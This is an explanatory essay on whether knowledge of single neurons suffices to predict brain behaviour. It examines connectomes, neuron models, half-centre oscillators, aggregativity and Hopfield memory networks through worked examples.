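# Why knowing how neurons work is not enough to predict what a brain does

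## The argument and its terms

The claim that knowing how neurons work is not enough to predict what a brain does belongs to the philosophy and theory of neuroscience. Its proponents think that perceiving, remembering, deciding and moving depend on how very large numbers of neurons connect with one another, so someone could know the mechanics of every cell and still be unable to work out what the whole brain will do. Philosophers, physiologists and physicists have argued about versions of this claim for more than fifty years. Some versions have become much easier to test since October 2024, when an international group published the wiring of a complete adult fly brain.

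### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, which incoming signals raise or lower. Branching fibres called dendrites collect signals from the senses or from other neurons, and another heavily branched fibre, the axon, carries the result onward (Jain and Lichtman, 2026, *From Pixels to Minds*). In most neurons, once the voltage passes a threshold, it shoots up and falls back within about a thousandth of a second. This pulse, called a spike, travels the length of the axon without shrinking, so the signal a neuron sends lies mostly in when and how often it spikes. But in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long whose nervous system biologists have mapped more often than any other, only a few neurons seem to spike, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and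 colleagues, 2025). Many of the others pass on graded changes of voltage.

A synapse is a contact where one neuron influences another. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a substance called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and acts on receptors in the receiving cell, making that cell more likely to spike (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, current flows between the two cells through tiny channels that join them. Neurons also release neuromodulators, such as dopamine or small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift well beyond the point of release and change how neurons and synapses behave for seconds, minutes or hours. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, about as many as the animal has neurons.

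A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace every cell from slice to slice. The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, was a composite of five animals and appeared in 1986 after about fifteen years of work with coloured pens on printed images. The hermaphrodite is usually said to have 302 neurons, though some recent counts give 300. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the 1986 map contains roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts onto muscle and 600 gap junctions.

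The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped 139,255 of them in the brain of one female, with 54.5 million chemical synapses between them. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped 166,691 neurons in a male, including those in the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. This connectome is complete in the sense that Berg's team traced essentially every neuron that anyone could trace, but they could assign both the sending and the receiving end to a finished cell for only 40% of the synaptic connections. The others have at least one end on a fragment not yet attached to a neuron.

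Even the number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Most textbooks and papers give 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that this figure comes from a 2009 study of only four male brains. He calculated that a sample of four can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find, of five elderly women, gives an average between 61 and 73 billion, and he found no clear explanation for the difference.

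Synapse counts come mainly from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) gives an average of 164 trillion, with a standard deviation of about 28 trillion, from the brains of five young men. The later review *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a rounder 150 trillion, and BioNumbers' *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has* gives about 7,000 per neuron. That last figure applies only to the 20 billion or so neurons of the neocortex, perhaps a quarter of the brain's 86 billion, so it is a mistake to multiply it by 86 billion to get a figure for the whole brain.

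Nobody has mapped a complete human connectome at the resolution of single synapses. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest piece mapped so far, a cubic millimetre of tissue that surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. It holds about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, and is about a millionth of a brain. People have checked only 104 of its neurons from end to end.

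### Levels, grades of knowledge and two senses of "predict"

This report distinguishes two levels. The micro level is that of single neurons, their membranes and their synapses. The macro level is that of brain-wide activity, cognition and behaviour, which range from simple to complex. Among the simplest is a rhythm, such as the alternating activity that drives walking or breathing. A behaviour such as a worm's search for lost food is more complex. The worm first makes sharp turns and searches nearby, then ranges more widely. The most complex are thoughts, such as remembering a friend's name or deciding whether to lend him money. The thesis could be true of thoughts and false of rhythms, so success in predicting a rhythm from thirty cells shows little about whether thoughts can be predicted from neurons.

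"Knowing how neurons work" can also refer to different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a laboratory could remove every neuron from a brain, keep it alive in a dish and record how it responds to any current or chemical. Those records would be **grade 1** knowledge, which covers how each neuron works alone. **Grade 2** adds the wiring, meaning which neuron contacts which, through how many synapses and of what kind. **Grade 3** adds every remaining physiological parameter (the strength of each synapse, the neuromodulators present and their locations, and any contributions from non-neuronal cells) and the state of the whole system at the starting moment, including the voltage of each membrane.

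An actual connectome falls short of grade 2. Electron microscopy shows a neuron's shape and its contacts but, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, very little of the ion channels and receptors that determine how excitable the cell is or how strongly a synapse acts. So when an animal simulated from a connectome does the wrong thing, the wiring may be correct and the missing knowledge may be grade 1.

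"Predict" has two senses as well. Prediction in practice is what people can work out with the data and computers they could have. Prediction in principle concerns what follows from the complete micro-level facts, whether or not anyone could work it out. The balls in a lottery drum obey ordinary mechanics, and their positions and speeds settle which one will drop out, but nobody can forecast the draw. Nobody concludes from this that a lottery involves something over and above the balls. (If the basic laws contain chance, what follows from the facts is a set of probabilities instead of one outcome. That complicates the definition without removing the distinction.)

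### One reflex, several answers

The knee-jerk is about the simplest thing a human nervous system does, but whether we can predict even this from knowing how neurons work depends on the level of that knowledge and on what we mean by "predict".

When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the tap stretches the quadriceps, the big muscle at the front of the thigh. Sensory fibres from that muscle fire and carry their spikes to the spinal cord. According to the textbook chapter *Spinal Reflexes*, each fibre makes many synapses there and reaches all the motor neurons that serve the quadriceps. The input raises the voltage of those motor neurons, some of them reach threshold and spike, the muscle twitches and the leg kicks. Physiologists call the circuit monosynaptic because the signal crosses only one synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

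Grade 1, the library of isolated cells, includes a sensory neuron that fires when its muscle stretches and a motor neuron that fires when its voltage passes a threshold, but not the fact that the sensory neuron contacts the motor neuron. If the same sensory fibres had instead excited the motor neurons of the hamstrings, the same tap would have bent the knee. Grade 1 knowledge is therefore not enough to predict the kick even in principle, however much computing power is available.

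Someone who knows the wiring of the knee-jerk reflex, as well as how its neurons work, can predict the kick, and students derive it on paper. Grade 2 knowledge therefore gives a critic of the thesis a clear counterexample, as long as the only prediction needed is that the leg will extend.

Wiring alone does not determine the size of the response. Most of the work on this concerns the soleus, a calf muscle with a similar reflex. According to the review *The neuromechanics of the soleus for fall prevention in aging*, the reflex weakens when a person goes from sitting to standing and often strengthens when the person is in danger of falling. It also changes within a single step. In *Modulation of soleus stretch reflexes during walking*, researchers triggered the electrical version of the reflex by stimulating a nerve. In their example of an uninjured walker, the response was large in the middle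 of the stance phase, when the calf was bearing load, and smallest in the later part of the swing, when a contraction could have made the person trip. The muscle's direct response to the shock stayed about the same size throughout, so a change in the stimulus is an unlikely explanation. The spinal cord's wiring doesn't change within a step either, so the difference comes from the cord's state at that instant, which is grade 3 knowledge. Wiring still matters, though. In their example of a participant with a partial spinal cord injury, the reflex remained large during the swing.

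In practice nobody measures the state of every cell in a walking person's spinal cord. A physiologist predicts the size of the reflex from the phase of the step the leg is in, which is a macro-level fact. Similarly, the doctor with the hammer expects a kick because she has tested many knees. The thesis concerns only prediction from the neurons, so it does not apply to forecasts like these.

### The five premises

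The argument for the thesis has five separate premises. They are usually presented together, and people who accept one tend to assume they have accepted all of them.

1. Neurons that connect with one another do things that none of them does alone.
2. The connections are too many and too specific for anyone to average them away.
3. The wiring leaves open what activity will run through it.
4. Small differences in the state of a brain can grow into large differences in what it does.
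5. A correct forecast of what a brain will do is not yet an understanding of it.

The conclusion is that knowing how individual neurons work, however thoroughly, does not enable anyone to predict cognition and behaviour.

Premise 1 applies to grade 1, the isolated cells, and it is weaker than it looks. No single gas molecule has a pressure, either, yet physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its molecules because it doesn't matter which molecule is where. A few averages can replace the details of each molecule. If brains were like that, grade 1 knowledge and a few statistics about typical connections would be enough.

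Premise 2 is meant to block this. It bears on the step from grade 1 to grade 2, and it says that the connections are both too many and too specific. Their number is a practical problem, because it makes them hard to map and compute. Their specificity also matters in principle, because it means that two brains with the same cells and the same averages could behave differently. Researchers can test the claim about specificity by copying a measured network, shuffling the copy's connections while keeping some of the statistics, and checking whether this rewired control still does what the original did.

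Premise 3 answers the objection that adding the wiring would be enough, so it bears on grade 2. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, regard a connectome as necessary but insufficient for understanding a nervous system. Among other things, they note that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into the strength of one's effect on the other, and that a connectome does not specify which neuromodulators are at work or how excitable each cell is at the time. But everything on their list apart from the animal's circumstances is a micro-level fact. If premise 3 is true, a predictor therefore needs more knowledge about neurons and their surroundings, and the premise does not support the view that cognition is independent of them.

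Premise 4 bears on grade 3, but only on prediction in practice. No instrument measures a voltage exactly, and if tiny errors grow, a forecast that begins from nearly the right state will eventually go wrong. The premise makes no difference to an ideal predictor that knows the exact state. It may also be possible to predict what kind of thing the animal will do but not the exact spikes of the next minute.

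Premise 5 applies at every grade, but it concerns understanding, so the conclusion about prediction doesn't depend on it. It is included because of a different reply, that a computer might learn from recordings to forecast a brain's activity without anyone understanding how the brain works. People disagree about whether such a forecast would count as understanding. Jain and Lichtman propose to measure understanding of a circuit by the ability to simulate its activity, to predict what happens when someone silences particular neurons or cuts particular connections, and to generate realistic synthetic wiring. On that definition, premise 5 is close to false. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing their internal causes, from an emulation, which also reproduces those causes down to a chosen level of detail. Premise 5 is more plausible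 for simulations than for emulations.

The strength of the conclusion therefore varies by grade. Premises 1 and 2, if they hold, establish it for isolated neurons in both senses of prediction, and few neuroscientists, if any, would deny it there. Premise 3 extends it to neurons plus wiring. For grade 3, the argument relies on premise 4 alone, which shows a limit on prediction in practice. None of the five premises shows that a brain's behaviour fails to follow from the complete micro-level facts, so that claim would need a separate argument.

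Reductionists and emergentists disagree about what the limits mean. Reductionists expect facts about neurons and their connections to eventually explain cognition. The physiologist Horace Barlow took a strong form of this view in 1972, when he tied perception to the activity of small numbers of single cells. Emergentists hold that the macro level has an organisation that needs its own concepts and laws, and they often cite the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different".

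## What neurons do together that none does alone

Someone can work out a great deal about a single neuron, and knowing how much makes it easier to see what connections add, which is the subject of premise 1.

### How far one neuron's equations go

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published five papers that explained how a spike arises. They worked on the giant axon of the squid, which is wide enough to take an electrode inside it. According to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, they began in the summer of 1947 with a voltage clamp, an electronic circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage by supplying whatever current this takes. An axon under the clamp cannot spike, so they could measure how the sodium and potassium currents depended on voltage and time. They then fitted equations to the measurements. The central equation,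 which *CellExcite* sets out term by term, is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -\bar g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - \bar g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) - \bar g_L\,(V-E_L) + I$$

On the left, C is the membrane's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and dV/dt is the rate at which its voltage changes. The first three terms on the right are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small constant leak. Each is a conductance multiplied by the difference between the present voltage and the voltage E at which that current would stop. I is any current from outside. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the maximum conductance is available. The voltage determines the value each of them moves towards and how fast it moves.

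The spike follows from this. A rise in voltage increases m, which lets sodium in, and the sodium raises the voltage further. This feedback produces the upstroke. Meanwhile h falls, which shuts off the sodium, and n rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down. When Hodgkin and Huxley calculated what the voltage would do without the clamp, they got a spike with the right shape and threshold. It travelled along the axon as a real one does and left a short period in which a second spike was hard to start. No single current does any of this. They did not need to know what carried the currents, and *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that the five papers never mention ion channels.

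Many questions about neurons need less detail. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, which goes back to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque in 1907, ignores the shape of the spike and keeps only its timing:

$$\tau\frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + R\,I(t)$$

The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value. R is the membrane's resistance and I(t) is the input current at time t, so a steady input I would eventually hold the voltage R·I above rest. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage changes. The equation does not produce spikes, so a separate rule records a spike and resets V to rest whenever V reaches a threshold.

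Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and a steady input would hold the voltage at 20 millivolts above rest. The voltage then takes 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds, to climb from reset to threshold, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. If the input would hold the voltage at only 14 millivolts above rest, the neuron never fires. Grade 1 knowledge therefore gives a testable prediction for one neuron with a known input.

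### Two units and a memory

An even simpler model neuron can show what connections add. The unit is either active (1) or silent (0). At each tick of a clock it adds up its inputs, and it is active at the next tick if they total at least 1. Suppose two of these units each receive a constant outside input of 1.

When the two units are unconnected, each receives exactly 1 at every tick, so both fire forever. If each inhibits the other through a connection of strength −1, a unit's input is 1 when the other is silent and 0 when the other is active, so at the next tick each unit does the opposite of what the other is doing now. If the pair starts in the state (1,0), with unit 1 active and unit 2 silent, unit 1 receives 1 and stays active, and unit 2 receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays silent. The state (0,1) persists in the same way. Someone who looks at the pair a thousand ticks later can tell which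 unit was active at the start, so the pair has a memory, although neither unit has one alone.

Starting from (0,0), both units receive 1 and fire together, then receive 0 and fall silent together, and the cycle repeats forever. A third arrangement, in which unit 1 inhibits unit 2 but unit 2 does not inhibit unit 1, shows that the pattern of connections matters as much as their presence.

| Starting state | No connection | Unit 1 inhibits unit 2 | Each inhibits the other |
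|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | goes to (1,1) | stays at (1,0) | stays at (1,0) |
| (0,1) | goes to (1,1) | ends at (1,0) | stays at (0,1) |
| (0,0) | goes to (1,1) | ends at (1,0) | alternates with (1,1) |
| (1,1) | stays at (1,1) | ends at (1,0) | alternates with (0,0) |

The units are the same in every column, so a complete description of each unit on its own cannot tell us which column applies.

The alternation in the last column is more fragile than the memory, because it requires both units to update at exactly the same instant. If unit 1 is slightly quicker, then from (0,0) it fires first, unit 2 receives 0 and stays silent, and the pair stays in (1,0). Real neurons share no clock, so for two of them to take turns, something besides mutual inhibition has to stop the active one from firing indefinitely.

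### Neurons that take turns

Charles Sherrington thought of walking as a chain of reflexes, in which each movement produced the sensation that set off the next. In 1911, the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown published an experiment from Sherrington's laboratory in Liverpool (Calabrese and Marder, 2026, *Blue plaque review series*). He cut the sensory nerve roots from a cat's hind legs, so that no such sensation could reach the spinal cord, and then cut through the cord above the part that serves those legs. The muscles that flex and extend the ankle still contracted in alternation, much as they do in stepping. Graham Brown proposed that the cord contains two groups of neurons, one for each muscle action, that inhibit each other. Physiologists now call this arrangement a half-centre oscillator.

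He also saw that two half-centres need not oscillate, since one could suppress the other indefinitely, as in the state (1,0). He suggested two ways that activity could switch sides. The active side might tire until its inhibition was too weak to keep the other silent, which modellers now call release. Or the silent side might recover enough excitation to start firing despite the inhibition, which they call escape.

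Leeches use both release and escape to time their heartbeat. According to *Neural circuits controlling behavior and autonomic functions in medicinal leeches*, two pairs of neurons set the timing, and the neurons in each pair inhibit each other. While one neuron fires, the calcium current that sustains its firing slowly fades, which brings it closer to releasing the other from inhibition. Meanwhile, the inhibition has lowered the other neuron's voltage. The low voltage slowly switches on an inward current, the H current, which raises the voltage again and helps the neuron escape the inhibition.

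Calabrese and Marder describe an experiment that closely resembles the two-unit example. Sorensen and colleagues blocked the natural inputs to a living leech heartbeat neuron and paired it with an electronic neuron built to behave like one. Both fired steadily while unconnected. When the experimenters switched on artificial inhibitory synapses between them, the two immediately began to fire in alternating bursts. This is good evidence for premise 1 in real tissue, since only the coupling had changed.

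In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* (2022), Morozova, Newstein and colleagues did something similar with pairs of neurons from the ganglion that controls a crab's stomach. These cells are silent when isolated. A computer measured both cells' voltages and injected the currents that inhibitory synapses between them would have produced, plus an artificial H current in each cell, and the cells burst in alternation. This is weaker evidence that wiring alone makes the difference, because the H current changed the cells too. But the team could vary both currents, and at some combinations of strength none of the pairs alternated. In pairs that worked by escape, a stronger H current sped up the rhythm because the silent cell recovered sooner. In pairs that worked by release, it slowed the rhythm because it prolonged the active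 cell's burst. The H current's effect on the rhythm therefore couldn't be predicted from the single cell without knowing how the two cells interacted.

We cannot assume that every alternating rhythm comes from a half-centre. *Fast Silencing Reveals a Lost Role for Reciprocal Inhibition in Locomotion* lists experiments on tadpoles, lampreys, turtles, mice and other vertebrates in which each side of the spinal cord kept producing bursts after surgeons separated the two. The paper still argues that mutual inhibition contributes to the rhythm in a way that earlier methods missed. Calabrese and Marder concede that researchers have not yet worked out the circuit that generates walking in vertebrates. But Premise 1 needs only some clear cases, and the leech is one.

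### When a whole is the sum of its parts

"More than the sum of its parts" is a vague phrase, and the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt made it precise by asking when a whole is only the sum. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, calls such a property aggregative and gives four conditions for it:

1. The property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
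2. It keeps its character, changing at most in amount, when someone adds or removes parts.
3. It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts the parts back together.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in ways that affect it.

The mass of a brain meets all four conditions, at least as far as a laboratory scale could detect. Rearranging the neurons leaves the total unchanged, removing some reduces it by their mass, and the masses of separate batches add up to the whole.

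The total number of spikes in a population is the sum of what each neuron fires in the working circuit, which can differ from what it fires alone. Someone with only grade 1 knowledge has to predict the total from isolated cells. For the two units over ten ticks, they would predict ten spikes each, or twenty in all, but the mutually inhibiting pair produces ten, whichever of the four states it starts in. The total therefore fails the fourth condition when the parts are neurons as they behave alone. It also hides the interesting difference between a pair holding a memory and a pair flashing on and off together, because both give the same count.

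The memory does worse on these conditions. Swapping the two identical units leaves it intact, but rearranging the connections so that only one unit inhibits the other destroys it. Removing one unit destroys the memory instead of halving it. Separating the units also destroys it, and putting them back side by side does not restore it unless their connections are restored too. The memory fails the fourth condition because it consists entirely of one unit inhibiting the other.

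Few properties meet these conditions, though. Wimsatt considers a list of examples and finds that only mass is truly aggregative. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less room mixed than apart. The stability of a pile of rocks fails in almost the same way as the two-unit memory, yet we still expect mechanics to explain a rockfall. So Premise 1 is true, but by Wimsatt's standard it is true of nearly everything whose parts are arranged in some way.

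### What happens once the coupling is known

A critic of the thesis can reply that nothing here is mysterious. The two units have a memory because each does the opposite of the other, and anyone who knows the units and the strengths of the connections can quickly derive the whole table above. In Wimsatt's example from electronics, a coil, a capacitor and a resistor oscillate when joined in a closed circuit with a voltage source, although none of them oscillates alone. Engineers calculate the frequency from the values of the components. Wimsatt considers the oscillation emergent, because it depends on how the parts are organised, but he also thinks it can be fully explained reductively.

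The half-centre oscillator also supports the critic's view. According to Calabrese and Marder, theorists showed mathematically that escape and release were possible before experimenters tested them by connecting living crab neurons through a computer, and the experiments confirmed the theory. Modellers of the leech heartbeat built their equations from measured synapses and currents, and the models showed that the heartbeat oscillator uses the mixture of escape and release.

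The reply assumes that neurons behave in a circuit as they do in isolation. Wimsatt takes from the ecologist Richard Levins a distinction between composed systems, such as an engineer's circuit, whose parts can be fully specified by studying them separately, and evolved systems, whose parts have developed together and may not separate cleanly. If brains are evolved systems in this sense, a neuron's behavior in a dish could be a poor guide to its behavior in the brain. The assumption is safe for grade 1 as the argument defines it, because that library covers every input a cell could receive in the brain. It is much less safe for the partial records that laboratories have.

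The critic is right that non-additivity shows only that grade 1 knowledge is not enough for prediction. Someone who also knows the wiring can predict that the two-unit pair will stay in whichever of the states (1,0) and (0,1) it starts in. The only thing they cannot predict is which state that is, because predicting it requires knowing the pair's present state, which belongs to grade 3.

### How much one cortical neuron does

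The neurons described so far have been simple. A pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell of the cerebral cortex, receives thousands of synapses on its branching dendrites, which do more than add up their inputs. Many of these synapses use NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage as well as on the neurotransmitter, so a synapse can have a larger effect when its neighbours are active.

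To measure how complicated this makes the cell, Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, trained artificial neural networks to imitate neurons. The work, which he first published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021, used a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell. The researchers fed the model random input spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would spike. Imitating an integrate-and-fire neuron took a network with a single hidden unit, or one computing element between input and output, while imitating the pyramidal cell took five to eight layers. With the NMDA receptors removed, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the extra complexity came from those receptors and their interaction with the shape of the dendrites.

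The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends partly on the kind of network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell to the same standard with a network whose internal units fade slowly, as a neuron's voltage does. It needed about 53,000 adjustable numbers, and a variant that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000, compared with about 10 million for Beniaguev's network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the original network was already close to its best performance with four layers. All these networks imitate a simulated neuron, which may leave out things that a living one does.

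Human neurons seem to be even more complex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks of every depth tested imitated a human cell model less well than a rat one. Models of the human cell can also produce about 25 independent local spikes in their dendrites at once, compared with 14 for the rat. In some human dendrites, input from either of two pathways sets off a local spike, but input from both together does not. This is the logical operation exclusive or. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, researchers used to think it required a network of several layers.

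This narrows premise 1, because single neurons do some of what people had credited to networks. It also makes grade 1 knowledge harder to get, and replacing the cells with simple on-off units may leave out something that matters. But it doesn't support the idea that behaviour depends on something beyond the facts about neurons. A dendritic tree is a set of interacting parts, and researchers calculate what the whole cell does from its membrane and shape, just as Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the spike from its currents.

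One simulated neuron has 1,278 input channels, and even a perfect model of it could predict its next spike only if the input on every channel were known. In a brain, those inputs come from other neurons, and the wiring determines which ones.

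## Does the number of connections make prediction impossible?

According to Premise 2, a brain's connections are too numerous and too specific to average away. People who argue that they are too numerous usually begin by citing a very large number.

### Counting possible brains

A connection from neuron A to neuron B differs from one from B to A, so n neurons form n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Each pair is either connected or not, which allows 2^(n(n−1)) wiring diagrams. Two neurons allow 4, three allow 64 and ten allow about 10^27. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* form 90,902 ordered pairs, which allow about 10^27,364 diagrams, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. This count does not include how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.

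But this is the number of possible brains, which doesn't measure how hard any actual brain is to predict. A particular worm has only one of these diagrams, which can be recorded as 90,902 yes-or-no answers in about 11 kilobytes. Similarly, a page of 3,000 characters could hold any of more than 10^4,000 texts, but this doesn't make the page hard to read. The work of simulating a brain depends on the connections it has, not the ones it could have had, because at each step a computer adds up the inputs that each neuron actually receives.

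The number of possible wiring diagrams does matter to someone who doesn't know the real one. They cannot try every diagram until they find the one that behaves like a worm, so they have to measure the wiring. The number also suggests how much grade 1 knowledge leaves open, but only if different diagrams produce different behavior. If nearly all of those 10^27,364 worms crawled and fed in the same way, not knowing which one was real would not make that behavior harder to predict.

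The number of synapses in a human brain is a practical obstacle to prediction. The neocortex alone has about 164 trillion, and listing them would take roughly a million gigabytes, at five or six bytes each to identify the receiving neuron and record the synapse's strength. Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, call a microscopic model of the human brain computationally intractable, although they accept that such modelling is feasible in theory. Their claim is therefore about prediction in practice, and it weakens as computers improve.

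In *Modular Biological Complexity*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch puts more weight on the variety of a living system's parts, which differ greatly and interact over distances from nanometres to metres and times from microseconds to years. He sees a possible way around this difficulty, according to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Engineers group the components of a circuit into modules and consider only how the modules affect one another. If the worm's neurons fell into ten modules of about thirty, there would be about 8,700 pairs inside modules and 90 between them, instead of 90,902. Nobody knows whether the brain divides up so neatly, or where the boundaries would lie.

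### Why a gas is easy to predict

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, roughly 150 million times as many as the neocortex has synapses. No computer could follow them all, but the air's pressure can be calculated from just their number, the volume and the temperature. So a large number of interacting parts does not by itself make a system unpredictable.

Large numbers make prediction easier here. A coin tossed 100 times typically lands heads 50 times, give or take 5, an error of 10%. In a million tosses the typical error is 0.1%, because the deviations mostly cancel. Pressure is an average over an enormous number of molecular collisions, so its random variation is far too small for an ordinary gauge to detect.

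In his 1948 essay "Science and Complexity", the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished problems by how many variables they have and whether those variables are organized. Nineteenth-century mechanics could predict the path of one ball on a billiard table, but two or three balls were surprisingly harder. With very many balls moving at random, statistics can answer questions about the whole table, such as how often a ball hits the cushion. Weaver called this disorganized complexity. Between the simple cases and the statistical ones are problems of "organized complexity", which have a moderate number of variables that form an organized whole, so averages miss what matters. The brain has a great many parts, but it could still belong in this group if they form such a whole.

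Physicists have a general method for problems that do average out, called mean-field theory. It replaces all the separate influences on one part with their average. Suppose that N units can each be +1 or −1, and that every unit pushes every other towards its own value with strength 1/N. The input to any unit is then the average activity of the others, and when N is large this is practically the same number, m, for all of them. If the units are noisy, a unit with input m will have an average activity of tanh(m/T), where T is the amount of noise and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. But the units are all alike, so this average must also equal m:

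$$m = \tanh(m/T)$$

A problem with billions of unknowns has become one equation with one unknown. When T is 0.5, the stable solutions are about 0.96 and −0.96, so nearly all the units have the same value. When T is above 1, the only solution is 0, and the units do not settle on either value.

The method works because each unit receives many weak inputs and it doesn't matter which unit sends which input. It fails for the pair of mutually inhibiting units described earlier because each has only one input, so there is nothing to average.

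### A memory that follows from simple rules

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield applied this way of thinking to the brain by comparing the problem to sound. Sound waves need collisions between molecules, but almost any reasonable force between the molecules will produce the waves. He wanted to know whether some mental abilities similarly arise from large numbers of simple neurons, whatever the neurons' details.

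His example was a memory that can retrieve a whole item from part of it, as when someone recalls a friend's name from the first syllable. The network is recurrent, meaning that its connections form loops, so a unit's output can come back to influence it. Each unit is either +1 (firing) or −1 (silent). To store a pattern, the network sets the connection strength between each pair of units, in both directions, to the product of their values in the pattern divided by the number of units. No unit connects to itself. The units then update one at a time. Each adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the connection strengths, and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

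Take four units and store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). Units 1 and 3 have the same sign, so the connection between them is +1/4, and so is the one between units 2 and 4. The other four connections are −1/4. Now damage the memory by flipping the first unit, which gives (−1, −1, +1, −1). When unit 1 updates, its total input is

$$\left(-\tfrac14\right)(-1)+\left(+\tfrac14\right)(+1)+\left(-\tfrac14\right)(-1)=+\tfrac34$$

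The input to unit 1 is positive, so the unit becomes +1 and the network restores the pattern in a single update. Updating another unit first changes nothing, because the inputs to units 2, 3 and 4 are −1/4, +1/4 and −1/4, so each keeps its value.

With two of the four units flipped, the network may not recover the stored pattern. From (−1, +1, +1, −1), it returns to that pattern if unit 1 or 2 updates first, but ends at the opposite, (−1, +1, −1, +1), if unit 3 or 4 updates first. The rule always makes a stored pattern's opposite stable as well.

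Hopfield also showed why such a network must settle. He defined a quantity called the energy, which has nothing to do with the fuel that neurons use:

$$E=-\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}s_is_j$$

Here s is the state of a unit and w is the strength of a connection. In the example, the damaged pattern has an energy of 0 and the stored one has an energy of −1.5. The energy falls whenever a unit changes in response to its input. Because the network has a finite number of states, the energy cannot keep falling. We can therefore predict, without tracing any of the network's paths, that it will settle.

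The proof requires symmetric connections and units that update one at a time. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, points out that if all the units update together, the network can flip between two states forever, even when the connections are symmetric. The pair of units did this when it started from (0,0).

### How many memories fit

A network stores several patterns by adding together the connection strengths for each one. When it recalls one pattern, the others push each unit slightly in one direction or the other. These pushes act as noise, which overwhelms the signal if there are too many patterns. In Hopfield's simulations of 100 units, the network almost always kept 5 stored patterns intact. With 15 patterns, about half changed to nearby states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended in quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

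Three years later, *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) derived the limit with mean-field theory. Because every unit connects to every other, the whole network can be replaced with one representative unit that receives the signal plus random noise. The amount of noise must match what a network of such units would produce, including the effect of each unit's errors on the others. Recall works up to about 0.138N patterns in a network of N units. At that limit, about 1.5% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong. Beyond it, the states that resemble the stored patterns disappear abruptly.

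The number of patterns a network can store depends on how much error is allowed in recall. If every unit must be correct, a large network of N units can store only about N/(2 ln N) patterns, a result that *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026) traces to Hopfield's noise argument. For 1,000 units, this is about 72 patterns instead of 138.

This is a serious counterexample to the claim that large numbers of connections prevent prediction. Remembering from a partial cue is a cognitive function, and the physicists derived it from rules for single units and connections. The derivation becomes more accurate as the network grows.

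But the derivation assumes that the patterns are random and unrelated to one another, that the network is extremely large, and that each unit connects to every other with equal strength in both directions. A neuron in the human neocortex contacts only a tiny fraction of the others, and connections often run in only one direction. When Hopfield allowed only one direction of connection between any two units, the network made more errors but still had stable memories. It also still worked when he reduced every connection to +1 or −1, though it could store only about two-thirds as many patterns for the same error rate. These results support his comparison with sound. But he tested these changes in networks of no more than 100 units, and Dehghani treats the model as a theorem about a possible circuit that real ones may or may not resemble.

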